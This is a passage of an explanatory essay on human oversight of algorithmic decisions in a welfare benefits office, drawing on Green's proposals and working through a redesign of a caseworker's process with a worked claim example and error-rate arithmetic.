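Green's evidence is strongest for predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. It applies less to deciding whether to stop a family's payments during an investigation, because there the caseworker contributes by considering the rent and the baby. Green also cites a study of a US child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so overseers sometimes succeed. AI has improved a great deal since his 2021 review, which makes human corrections of its factual predictions less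 valuable but doesn't settle who should make the moral choice.

Green also opposes letting algorithms run alone. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision. The agency would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, testing ordinary volunteers first and then the staff who would use it. The public would review the report, and the agency would need approval before putting the algorithm into use.

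Green would base the arrangement on how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. He would largely automate a decision that needs little discretion if the algorithm is trustworthy, and leave a decision that needs a lot of discretion to humans alone if the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, humans would decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

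On this approach, a benefits office could let software check whether a form is complete and stop asking the caseworker to sign the result. Her signature adds no protection there and could get her blamed for the software's mistakes. Stopping a family's payments requires discretion, so that decision should stay with her, provided the office gives her the means to make it. If the office can't do that, removing her signature would at least make it clear that the software decides, and might lead people to question the system.

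### Redesigning the caseworker's job

A redesigned process for the caseworker might look like this.

| Now | After the redesign | What the change is meant to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Payments stop unless she dismisses the flag | Payments continue unless she decides to stop them | Felt responsibility |
| She gets forty files a day | She gets twelve, and any others wait | Vigilance |
| She sees the fraud score first | She records her own judgement first | Skill and vigilance |
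| She has to defend only her dismissals | She gives a short reason for every decision, and colleagues review a random sample | Willingness to disagree |
| A manager tells the system to cut overpayments by a tenth | A manager writes and signs the rules it follows | The manager's honesty |

The system still flags forty claims and sends each claimant a question about the suspicious item. Suppose the answers settle thirty of the claims. The caseworker gets the other ten, plus two chosen at random from the thirty. She handles those two without seeing a score or the claimant's answer, so she and the recruit still get some practice on simple cases. At 35 minutes each, the twelve claims fill a seven-hour day.

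The claimant with the £900 deposit doesn't reply because she is arranging a funeral. The caseworker receives her file with the bank statements but no score. She notes that the money could be wages or a gift and rings the claimant, who says it was a loan from her sister. The caseworker decides to let the payments continue. The screen shows a score of 0.83 only after she has decided, along with an objection that the deposit resembles a month's wages. The objection is reasonable, so she asks for a record of the sister's transfer and closes the case when it arrives.

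The new process could still lead to more mistakes than the old one, which wrongly suspended four in a hundred honest claimants. The caseworker wrongly suspended eight when she judged alone. Suppose the system flags six of those eight suspensions as mistakes and she reverses three. She would still wrongly suspend five people. To do better than the old process, she would have to reverse at least five of the six, without following the system's advice to suspend many people she had rightly cleared. Asking claimants first should prevent some errors, but nobody can say how many without trying it.

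The agency could therefore introduce the new process in a randomly chosen half of its offices and compare wrongful suspensions and missed fraud between the two halves. The unaided files would also give the agency its first measure of caseworkers' skill. At two a day, each caseworker would complete about 440 a year, and a colleague could independently assess some of the same files to see whether her judgement was getting worse.

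The redesign also costs money. When more hard cases arrive than the caseworkers can handle, payments continue while the files wait, and some of that money will go to people who are cheating. The agency can then hire more staff or flag fewer claims. Under the old process, it could send the caseworker more files without spending more, and honest claimants were harmed by the mistakes she no longer had time to catch.
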